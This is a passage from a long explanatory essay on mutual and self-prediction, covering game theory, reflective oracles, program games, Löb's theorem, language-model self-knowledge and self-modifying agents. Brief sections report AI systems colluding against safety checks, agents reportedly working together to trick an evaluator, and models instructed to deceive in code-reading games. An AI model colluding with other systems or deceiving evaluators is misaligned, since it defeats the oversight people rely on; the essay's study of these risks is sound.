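Wisconsin's high-risk label, like the city's traffic officers in the previous section, takes effect on only one side of a threshold. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities, the label applies below 75.5%, and it raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points. A student with a 73% chance without the label then has a 78% chance with it. No score is right for this student, because a score below 75.5% triggers the label and raises the chance to 78%, while any other score leaves it at 73%. But a score of 75.5% is off by only 2.5 points, whereas the best forecast for the city's bridge is off by 50. Even if the label raised the chance by 12 points, the top of the confidence interval, the unavoidable error would be 6 points.

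A case from 2025 comes closer to Ismael's box, which receives the prediction and responds to it. People bet on which words the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase would use in its earnings call on October 30. At the end of the call, chief executive Brian Armstrong mentioned the betting and read out several of the words he hadn't yet used. Anyone who had given those words a low chance was wrong, and more data about Coinbase wouldn't have helped them. But Armstrong made all of the words come up, so a forecast of 100% would have been right. A fully contrary speaker would also have avoided the words that bettors were sure about.

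Nobody has counted how many predictions affect their own outcomes, so the claim that feedback is routine is an inference from the kinds of systems that produce it. We should expect feedback wherever a prediction decides what people see, what they pay or how others treat them, which covers a large share of commercial and medical software. The measured effects range from about 19 percentage points for a single place in a search ranking to a few points, or possibly none, for school warnings. None of these effects reverses the prediction, and the strongest ones make it come true. However, search users, voters and students have little to gain from proving a forecast wrong, so this evidence doesn't show how often competitors, who do gain from it, behave like contrary programs.

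## Agents that predict one another

Rivals who gain from proving a forecast wrong usually make forecasts of their own. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players choose heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ.

If both players know a definite prediction of their choices, one of them will want to deviate from it. If the prediction is heads for both, the mismatcher does better by switching to tails. The matcher then switches to tails, the mismatcher to heads, and the matcher back to heads, which returns them to the original prediction. This cycle covers all four possible outcomes, so none of them is a fixed point.

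A second problem is the regress "I predict that you predict that I predict", in which each player simulates the other and neither simulation finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by speculating about what Westley expects him to think. The regress can also occur without rivalry. If two friends want to meet at a café and don't mind which one, they still never finish if each simulates the other to find out where the other will go.

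Game theory handles the first problem with probabilities. If both players choose heads half the time, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't explain how two players who start out knowing nothing about each other would come to expect those probabilities.

### Beliefs with a grain of truth

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game endlessly and learn by Bayes's rule. Each player starts with a list of strategies the opponent might be using, gives each a probability, and raises the probabilities of those that predict the opponent's moves well. A player's beliefs have a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if this holds for every player, they learn to predict one another and end up playing almost as in a Nash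 equilibrium.

Even if a player initially gives the other player's true strategy a probability of only one in a million, its total prediction error will exceed that of someone who knew the strategy all along by at most about 20 bits, however long the game lasts.

Kalai and Lehrer's example uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, both get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each considers only strategies that cooperate until some round, or forever, but defect permanently once the other player defects. A player who is nearly certain that the other will start defecting in round 50 does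 best by starting in round 49, which is also one of these strategies. Each player's best reply is always a strategy the other considers possible.

This works only because the list is so short. If each player instead considers every computable strategy, no program can compute the best reply, because it would have to weigh up infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. The best reply is therefore missing from the other player's list. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that adding it doesn't help, because this changes the other player's beliefs and so their best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's list. The players need a list that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that same list.

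John Nachbar showed in 1997 that no list can have this property if it also meets some reasonable-looking conditions. In matching pennies, the argument is roughly this. Suppose the matcher's strategy is on the list. One condition requires the list to contain a deterministic strategy that always picks a move to which the matcher gives at least some minimum probability, say 5%. Another requires it to contain the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. Now let the mismatcher play the swapped strategy. It is deterministic and on the list, so the matcher should learn to predict it and win every round. But in each round the matcher has at least a 5% chance of making the opposite move, so it keeps losing at least 5% of the rounds. Either the matcher hasn't learned to predict the mismatcher, or it isn't making good use of the prediction.

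The swapped strategy is a contrary program, and Nachbar's result is a diagonal argument about learning.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they may be unable to compute. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, which returns answers about programs that may consult the same oracle. It works as follows:

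1. A program submits a question about some program T, possibly itself, and a number p. The question is whether the probability that T outputs 1 is above or below p.
2. If the probability is above p, the oracle returns "above", and if it is below p, the oracle returns "below".
3. If the probability is exactly p, neither answer is correct, and the oracle may choose between them at random, with any odds.

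A contrary program might query the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above or below one half, then output 0 if the oracle returns "above" and 1 if it returns "below". If the oracle always returned "above", the program would never output 1, so "above" would be wrong. If the oracle always returned "below", the program would always output 1, so "below" would be wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Its probability of outputting 1 then equals p, the only case in which the oracle may toss a coin.

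If the program's query uses a threshold of 0.7 instead of one half, the oracle must return "above" 30% of the time. The program then outputs 1 in the other 70% of cases, so its probability of outputting 1 is again exactly at the threshold.

A program can find its own probability of giving a certain output, to any precision, by asking the oracle whether the probability is above one half, then above a quarter or three quarters, and so on. It can't find the exact value this way, because the oracle answers randomly when asked about that value. So a program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer can't make the oracle wrong. As with calibration, the answer is only about a probability, not about what the program will do this time.

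The oracle also gives a consistent outcome in matching pennies. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to choose heads than tails, and then plays the best reply. If the matcher were more likely to choose heads, the mismatcher would always choose tails, so the matcher would always choose tails too, contradicting the assumption. The same argument rules out a bias towards tails, so both must choose heads with probability one half, as in the Nash equilibrium. Neither player has a reason to randomise, because each is indifferent between heads and tails. The randomness comes from the oracle, whose answers break the tie in the proportions that keep both players indifferent.

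Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist, using a fixed-point argument that doesn't show how to find one. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that at least one is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses for each answer that eventually settles on the right one, although we can't always tell when it has settled. The halting problem is also limit-computable, because we can guess "runs forever" and change the guess if the program stops.

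### What players can learn with a shared oracle

Wyeth, Leike, Taylor and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a list of strategies that solves Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The list contains every strategy that can be computed with or without the oracle, so it also contains the best replies to beliefs about the list. Players who know which game they are repeating come ever closer to playing a Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper suggested this but did not fully prove it.

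If players don't know the game, or even that other players exist, they may never find out, because a Bayesian player can wrongly believe that trying anything new is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore let the players use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a possible world at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. With this extra exploration, the chance that each player's strategy is close to a best reply approaches 100%.

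Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the list breaks one of its conditions. The list contains a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle about the t-th program in an enumeration of all programs and takes the action that program is less likely to take, so no deterministic program can match it in every round. In the round when the strategy reaches itself, the oracle must answer at random.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection in 2001. If we add a tiny random amount to each payoff in matching pennies, the players will almost never be exactly indifferent, so they won't randomise. At least one of them will then either fail to predict the other or fail to exploit the prediction. Wyeth and colleagues reply that in their setting nobody can add arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two choices exactly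 equal in value. This reply is sound, but it means the result depends heavily on the oracle getting ties exactly right.

The players must also all use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each asks an oracle whether the other will keep left, planning to do the same. An oracle can consistently answer that both will keep left or that both will keep right, so drivers who consult different oracles may crash even though each oracle is consistent. The shared oracle thus acts as a convention. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for players in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture.

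Cruder methods can reach the equilibrium frequencies without an oracle. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that if each player always chooses the best reply to the other's past frequencies, those frequencies approach the equilibrium in any game where one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, however, this method produces long runs of heads or tails, which an opponent who noticed them could exploit.

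### Agents that predict themselves as well

The players so far have beliefs about everyone except themselves. Meulemans and colleagues propose embedded Bayesian agents, which instead form beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and it learns about itself in the same way that it learns about the world.

An agent's own choice can be evidence about what others will do. Suppose an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability q. It then expects 2q points if it cooperates and 3 − 2q if it defects, so it should cooperate if q is above three quarters. Against an exact copy, q is 1, and cooperating brings 2 points instead of 1. Under standard game theory, the agent should still defect, because its choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and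 colleagues reply that this treats the choice as an intervention from outside the universe, which an embedded agent can't make. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and the mathematics doesn't settle it.

The framework has three main results:

- If the agents' beliefs have a grain of truth, their play approaches an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar it is to the others.
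- Beliefs with a grain of truth are possible even for agents that consider every computable universe. The proof uses either a reflective oracle or a new variant, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agents' shared prediction model.
- If an agent gives simpler universes a higher probability, it will always treat its own policy and its environment as related, because a universe whose parts share code has a shorter description.

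A reflective oracle assigns arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, and these outputs affect the agents' predictions. The new variant avoids this, but all the agents must start with the same beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

The equilibrium can also be bad. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy in any environment, some beliefs make that policy the best reply. An agent might believe, for example, that departing from its routine would be strong evidence that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never depart, so it would never discover its mistake.

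These agents are not computable, and Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation, such as a neural network, will lack a grain of truth. They don't know whether the benefits would then shrink gradually or disappear. They point out that a language model trained on interactions between agents avoids the regress because it predicts without simulating anyone. Its predictions can still be wrong, however.

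### Self-reference without a contrary side

Defenders of the rarity view can reply that mutual prediction causes problems only when someone benefits from defying the prediction. If both players in matching pennies want to match, both choosing heads is a fixed point, and so is both choosing tails. They still have to settle on one, which people often do by habit or by talking beforehand.

Self-reference alone is certainly harmless. A quine is a program that prints its own complete text. Here is one in English:

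> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A quine is an instruction that, when followed, prints its own text. It contains a full description of itself, and its output matches that description because nothing in it reverses the result. The contrary program gets its own text the same way, and the contradiction comes only from its last step, which does the opposite of what was predicted.

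The regress is also easy to stop when no agent tries to defy the other's prediction. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent's response to it and copies the result. If two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and the programs back up the chain copy that choice. If the probability of cooperating outright is 5%, the chain has 20 links on average.

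Being hard to predict can even be a disadvantage. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that an agent will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that the agent will also take an open box containing $1,000. Gary Drescher proposed a version called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent runs the predictor and learns whether the closed box is full. Whatever the result, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can foresee this choice from the agent's design, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a weaker agent that reliably took one box would have received $1 million.

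In a formal version of Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor each search for proofs about the other, and the result depends on which has the stronger axioms. If the agent's axioms imply that whatever the predictor proves is true, the agent can prove that the closed box will be full if it takes only that box, so it takes one box. If the predictor has the stronger axioms, the agent can work out the prediction but can't prove that it matches the agent's own choice. The agent therefore treats the contents of the closed box as fixed, takes both boxes, and finds the closed one empty.

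### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this makes cooperation stable in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Neither player can then gain by submitting anything else. But an extra comment in one of the programs is enough to make both defect.

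Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a more robust program called FairBot. It searches for a proof, shorter than k characters, that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when k is large enough. We might expect them to defect, because each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, so both searches would fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and at first none of them gave both the right answer and a valid reason for it.

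The two copies cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. The original theorem concerns proofs of any length, so it doesn't cover programs that have to stop searching. Critch proved a version for bounded proofs. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. We write a sentence S that means "if S has a short proof, then P is true". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.
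2. Suppose S has a short proof. We can then also prove, in a few more lines, that S has a short proof. Putting the two together gives a proof of P, which is still under k characters.
3. Both copies would find this proof and cooperate, so P would be true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if S has a short proof, then P is true. But that is exactly what S means, so we have now proved S.
5. This proof has a fixed length, except that it must mention the number k, which takes only about as many characters as k has digits. If k is large, the proof therefore counts as short, and by step 4, P is true.

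The copies avoid the regress because each reasons about what the other's search would find instead of running the other. The same theorem also limits how far an agent can trust its own proofs, which matters for agents that rewrite themselves.

Critch's result also covers programs that are not copies. If two programs both cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will, and both search far enough, they cooperate with each other, even if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. As long as FairBot's axioms prove nothing false, it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so an opponent can still behave contrarily but can't exploit FairBot to get the 3 points for defecting alone.

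The theorem shows only that some search limit is large enough, and the time needed for a blind search through all texts of k characters grows exponentially with k. Both players must also be sure that the code they read is the code that will run. People can publish the billions of numbers that make up a neural network, but nobody knows how to prove much about what a large network will do.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. They also formalized the theory for bounded proofs in Lean. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulated population where successful programs became more common.

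Duclaux and colleagues regard cooperation between AI systems as a possible danger. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another or have two systems argue against each other, and these methods fail if the systems cooperate against the people who rely on them. The experiments use small sets of programs in one simple game, so they provide little evidence of how much transparency real systems would need to collude.

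### Language models as players

Language models let researchers test these ideas on systems not designed for program games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first checked whether models can predict a strategy's behavior from its code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

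OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a random string. Smaller models did much better when they reasoned step by step before answering, and Mistral Small went from 40% to 80%. The models were less accurate on programs that make random choices. All of these models are now well behind the best. The task involves no mutual prediction, however, because none of the programs reads the model's code or reacts to its forecast.

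In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 played against each other by writing programs. Each pairing had ten runs of ten rounds. Before every round, each copy could read the program its opponent had submitted in the previous round, and the new programs could read each other's code as they played. Some copies were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Only the last group wrote feints into its programs, but it did not substantially outscore its opponents.

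The experiment shows that a player can have both a motive to be unpredictable and permission to deceive, and still gain little. But it used a single model and short games, so we can't conclude that deception never helps when code is visible. Transparency also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by trial and error failed to reach a cooperative equilibrium.

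Models also play such games without visible code. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from 2026, describes them as "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma, although one older model, GPT-4, defected permanently after its opponent defected once. The researchers who found this also noticed a gap between the model's predictions and its actions, which they tried to close by having it predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. According to the overview, small additions to the prompt can easily change how models play. A rival who can influence the prompt therefore has an easier way to control a model's behaviour than predicting it.

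### Who gains from being predictable

Whether mutual prediction leads to contradictions depends mainly on whether each side gains or loses when the other predicts it correctly. A penalty taker loses if the goalkeeper guesses the right side, and a tax inspector loses if firms know which accounts the inspector will check. In contrary interactions like these, no definite public prediction can be reliable, but the players can still predict each other's probabilities. A player who randomises with the right probabilities limits its losses, as in Hibbard's game between predictor and evader. If a player follows a deterministic plan instead, the outcome depends on which player has more computing power.

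Partners, by contrast, gain from being easy to predict. This is true of drivers on a narrow road, a supplier and a regular customer, and two companies negotiating a long contract, so they signal, sign contracts and keep promises. Prediction feedback then helps the predictor, because each side adjusts its behaviour to fit what the other expects.

In many other cases, the agent being predicted doesn't care whether the prediction is right. A café can correctly expect a commuter at eight every morning for years, because the commuter gains nothing by coming at nine. But this can change as soon as the predictor uses the prediction. If the café starts to raise its prices just before eight, the commuter has a reason to come earlier.

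An agent often wants another agent to predict some things about it but not others. A house buyer wants the seller to predict correctly that the buyer will walk away if the price is too high, but not to know the most the buyer would pay. Agents can also be predictable to each other while acting in ways that someone else doesn't expect. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

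## Agents that predict and rewrite themselves

A predictor can protect itself from a rival by keeping its predictions secret or by having more computing power. An agent that predicts itself can do neither, because it is both the predictor and the target. But it normally gains nothing from proving its own predictions wrong. Self-prediction can still cause trouble when an agent weighs its options, forms beliefs about its own beliefs, or decides whether to trust a changed version of itself.

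### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant use this choice to show how an agent that reasons about itself can go wrong.

One common way for an agent to choose between $5 and $10 is to calculate how much money to expect given each action. If the agent already knows it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, and calculating what to expect given that it takes the $5 means dividing zero by zero. The better the agent predicts its own choice, the less it can learn about the alternative from this method.

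An agent that relies on proofs avoids the division but can take the wrong bill. Let A be the agent's program and U a program for the world, each with access to the other's code. U pays out whatever A takes. A searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A takes 5, U pays x, and if A takes 10, U pays y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If A searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, contrary to what we would expect.

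Löb's theorem applies to any system of axioms strong enough to reason about its own proofs. If such a system proves "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it also proves P. So a system that cannot prove P also cannot prove that P would be true if the system proved it.

Now let P be the sentence "if A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. A then finds a proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
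2. U pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. The axioms are strong enough to carry out steps 1 to 3, so they prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, they also prove P.
5. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The claim that U pays nothing if A takes the $10 is logically true, but only because A never takes it. More thinking doesn't help, and A never gets the experience that would correct its mistake.

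The example is slightly contrived, because A takes the $5 only when it finds a proof. A less contrived agent would search proofs from shortest to longest for one that shows what both actions pay, then take the action that pays more. It would take the $10, because it is easy to prove directly that each bill is worth its face value. But if the world is harder to predict, the direct proof gets longer while the spurious one stays short, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

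Adding uncertainty often fails too. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it does. Uncertainty about its own hardware lets the agent imagine how it might come to take an unlikely action, but the scenario it imagines is not necessarily sensible. For example, an agent that almost always turns left might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Because many other things would go wrong in that case, it might keep turning left for a bad reason.

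A better remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. One way is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do. This rule deliberately makes the agent a contrary program that contradicts its own predictions, and it lets the agent learn from experience what the $10 is worth.

Even so, an unpredictable action can have different results from the same action done as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it. But an agent that learned from this that stealing is profitable, and planned to steal, would not get the job.

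People easily take the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant are not worried that intelligent machines will fail to. They use the problem to show that nobody has a good formal account of what it means to consider an action you won't take. The spurious proof also requires an agent that has its own source code and searches for proofs about it. A system that estimates each bill's value from past payments would not make this mistake.

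### When AIXI predicts its own actions

AIXI, the standard model of an ideal agent outside its environment, avoids such problems because it doesn't predict its own actions. It treats them as free choices and predicts only the environment's responses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct way to change this, a "joint AIXI" that predicts the whole history of actions and observations as a single sequence, as if the same kind of program had produced both.

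In the simplest example, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives the same number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this pattern. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the reward will match the action, even though it always has.

The difference comes from how the two agents weigh their hypotheses. AIXI judges a hypothesis only by how well it predicts the environment. Joint AIXI also counts how well the hypothesis predicts the agent's actions, so a hypothesis that predicts actions well can gain weight while being wrong about rewards. An adversary that chooses the actions can exploit this repeatedly.

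The adversary stands in for the agent. AIXI isn't computable, so none of its hypotheses describes how it chooses its actions, and Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst about those actions. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one of the harmful sequences. No program that follows a fixed rule could produce one in this world, because the harmful sequences are not computable. The result proves that an agent can fail to learn a trivial world by predicting itself, but it gives little reason to expect a real system to fail this way.

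Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 100% because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 100% is a small change that removes much of the problem, since joint AIXI then learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

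Reflective oracles offer a more complete solution because they let an agent include its own policy among its hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues use them to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. But such an agent has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat a chance to improve its own thinking.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Imagine a friend with a scanner that can read your beliefs precisely. The friend asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you are sure at 10 a.m. that the claim is true, your probability is above 80%, so the claim is false. If you are sure it is false, your probability is below 80%, so it is true. The best you can do is stay so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will read your probability as below it.

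Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, use this example to explain logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They treat each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover slowly works through everything that follows from the axioms. The method counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. They prove that a computable logical inductor exists.

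Logical inductors eventually handle intrinsic hardness well. If an efficient program generates a series of provable statements, their prices approach $1 long before the theorem prover reaches them. If it instead generates a series of programs that never halt, the prices of claims that they halt by any computable deadline approach zero. This holds even when the axioms can't prove that the programs run forever.

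The scanner problem is different, because the statement is about the price itself. Suppose there is a new statement each day, "the price of this statement today is below 80 cents". If the price kept coming out at 70 cents, the statement would be true every day, and a trader could buy at 70 cents and collect $1. If it kept coming out at 90 cents, the statement would be false every day, and a trader could sell at 90 cents and pay out nothing. Either trader would make unlimited profits, so a logical inductor's prices must approach 80 cents.

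A trader with a sharper cutoff might buy at 79.9 cents and sell at 80.1, like the gambler in the bridge example. The definition excludes a trader that jumps from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, because orders must change continuously with the price. A permitted trader must therefore neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the inductor can settle on that price. Foster and Hart's weaker test of calibration also excludes such abrupt jumps.

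A logical inductor also learns its own prices to within a margin that shrinks over time. Its trust in its future prices is limited in a similar way. If it learns that its price for some statement will later be above 80 cents, it should normally price the statement at 80 cents or more today. This rule fails for the statement "my later price for this statement will be below 80 cents". An inductor that knew the later price would be above 80 cents would know that the statement was false, and should price it at zero. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove self-trust only for an inductor with slightly blurred information about its future prices.

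These results hold only in the limit, and the bounds on how quickly the prices improve are poor. The algorithm is also inefficient. Each day it has to find prices that a growing collection of simulated traders can't exploit. A logical inductor doesn't make decisions, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't know whether it has sensible beliefs about what would follow if a false statement were true. An agent facing the five-and-ten problem needs such beliefs.

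### What language models know about themselves

Researchers can test a language model's self-knowledge by having it predict its own behavior and checking the prediction. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate the chance that they would answer a given question correctly. The models did this well and partly generalized to new kinds of questions, though their estimates there were poorly calibrated.

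In 2024 Felix Binder, Owain Evans and colleagues tested whether language models could predict their own behaviour, such as whether their response to a certain prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained each model to predict itself, and trained other models to predict it from records of its behaviour. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models each predicted themselves better than another model could. When the researchers deliberately changed a model's behaviour, it still predicted itself accurately. The models therefore seem to have had some information about themselves that the records didn't contain. But the method worked only on simple tasks, not on more complex ones or those that differed too much from the training examples.

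In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested self-knowledge more directly by inserting a known concept into a model's internal activity and asking whether the model noticed anything unusual. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, identified the concept about a fifth of the time. All of these models are now well behind the most capable ones, so the experiments show that some self-prediction is possible, but not how good it has become.

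Binder and colleagues' models made each prediction separately from the behaviour it was about, so the prediction could not influence the outcome. When a model writes down a plan and then acts on it in the same conversation, the plan can influence what the model does. Most models have no reason to depart from their plans, but a user can create one by telling the model to predict its answer and then give a different one.

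A model can predict its response to an ordinary prompt by running a copy of itself, but this takes as much computation as answering, and any random choices may turn out differently in the copy. The time-limited diagonal argument rules out a faster method that is right about every prompt, though the experiments suggest that shortcuts work for some simple prompts.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that changes itself has to judge whether the changed version will still pursue its goals. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between this and building a separate successor. They compare it to planning a drive to an unfamiliar city, where you plan the route but not every step and rely on your later self to work out the rest. A successor is most useful when it is more capable than its maker, but then the maker can't predict exactly what it will do.

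In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only on proof. Suppose that agent A does something only if it can prove from its axioms, T, that doing so is safe. It considers building B, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same axioms. A might reason as follows:

1. B will take an action only if it has proved from T that the action is safe.
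2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything B does will be safe.

To use step 2, A has to prove it from T for every possible action. Löb's theorem then implies that T proves every action to be safe, including disastrous ones. So if T is useful, A can't prove step 2 and can't use this argument to justify building B. This is the Löbian obstacle. A can still check any particular proof that B shows it, but it can't approve all of B's future proofs in advance.

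An agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T5 can approve a successor that uses T4, which can approve one that uses T3, and so on until the chain ends at T0 after five generations. Each generation has weaker axioms than the one before, but a self-improving agent would want its successor's axioms to be at least as strong as its own.

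Trusting too easily is also dangerous. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that trust their future selves without a reason, and so put off a task forever. Each day, waiting looks sensible because the agent expects to do the task tomorrow. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

Some people think the obstacle arises only because an agent is required to prove everything inside its own axioms. According to the LessWrong post *escaping the loebian obstacle*, an agent that reasons with a logic must already believe that the logic is sound, even if the logic can't prove it, and this belief extends to other agents' proofs. This fairly describes how mathematicians treat one another's proofs, but a designer still has to specify how the agent may use the belief when it plans. If the agent can use it as an additional axiom, Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged system. If the belief stays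 outside the system, the agent needs another level of reasoning, which raises the question of trust again.

Another response is to limit what the system can change about itself. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* suggests assuming a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the rest of the system becomes very capable. The system would then never have to approve a replacement for the part that does the approving. This rules out full self-improvement but makes the safety argument easier.

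A third option is to reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (*Understanding Trust*, 2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They look for properties that "tile", meaning that an agent with these properties has no motive to change them, so they repeat from one version of the agent to the next like tiles on a floor.

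Their first result concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy, meaning its response to every possible situation, in a single calculation. They assume that the agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For any policy that involves self-modification, another earns the same reward by behaving the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has decided everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

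A more realistic agent decides on one situation at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it pressed red the first time, it expects to earn more by pressing red the second time. Such an agent might want to modify itself to coordinate better. To prove that it won't, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it faces no problems of this kind. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", and write that tiling theorems are a long way from offering significant practical advice.

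### Proof before every change

The best-known design for a program that improves itself is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2003. *Gödel Machines* describes a program whose starting code includes a proof searcher and axioms about the program's hardware, code and goal. When the searcher finds a proof that a rewrite would be useful, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher.

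A rewrite is "useful" here if making it is better than continuing to look for other rewrites. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because the machine has first proved that it isn't worth waiting for a better one. The guarantee depends on the axioms and doesn't cover improvements that the machine can't prove useful.

Schmidhuber argues in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) that if there is no provably useful rewrite, humans won't find one either. This is plausible only if humans also have to prove that their changes are useful. Programmers often improve software with changes whose benefits nobody could prove. For example, a new tool for running tests may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how each agent's language model was trained.

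The Löbian obstacle adds to the problem. A Gödel machine might be able to prove that a faster sorting routine is useful, because it can work out everything the routine will do. But a new proof searcher would go on to make rewrites that the old one can't predict. If both use the same axioms, the old searcher can't assume that all of the new one's future proofs will be right.

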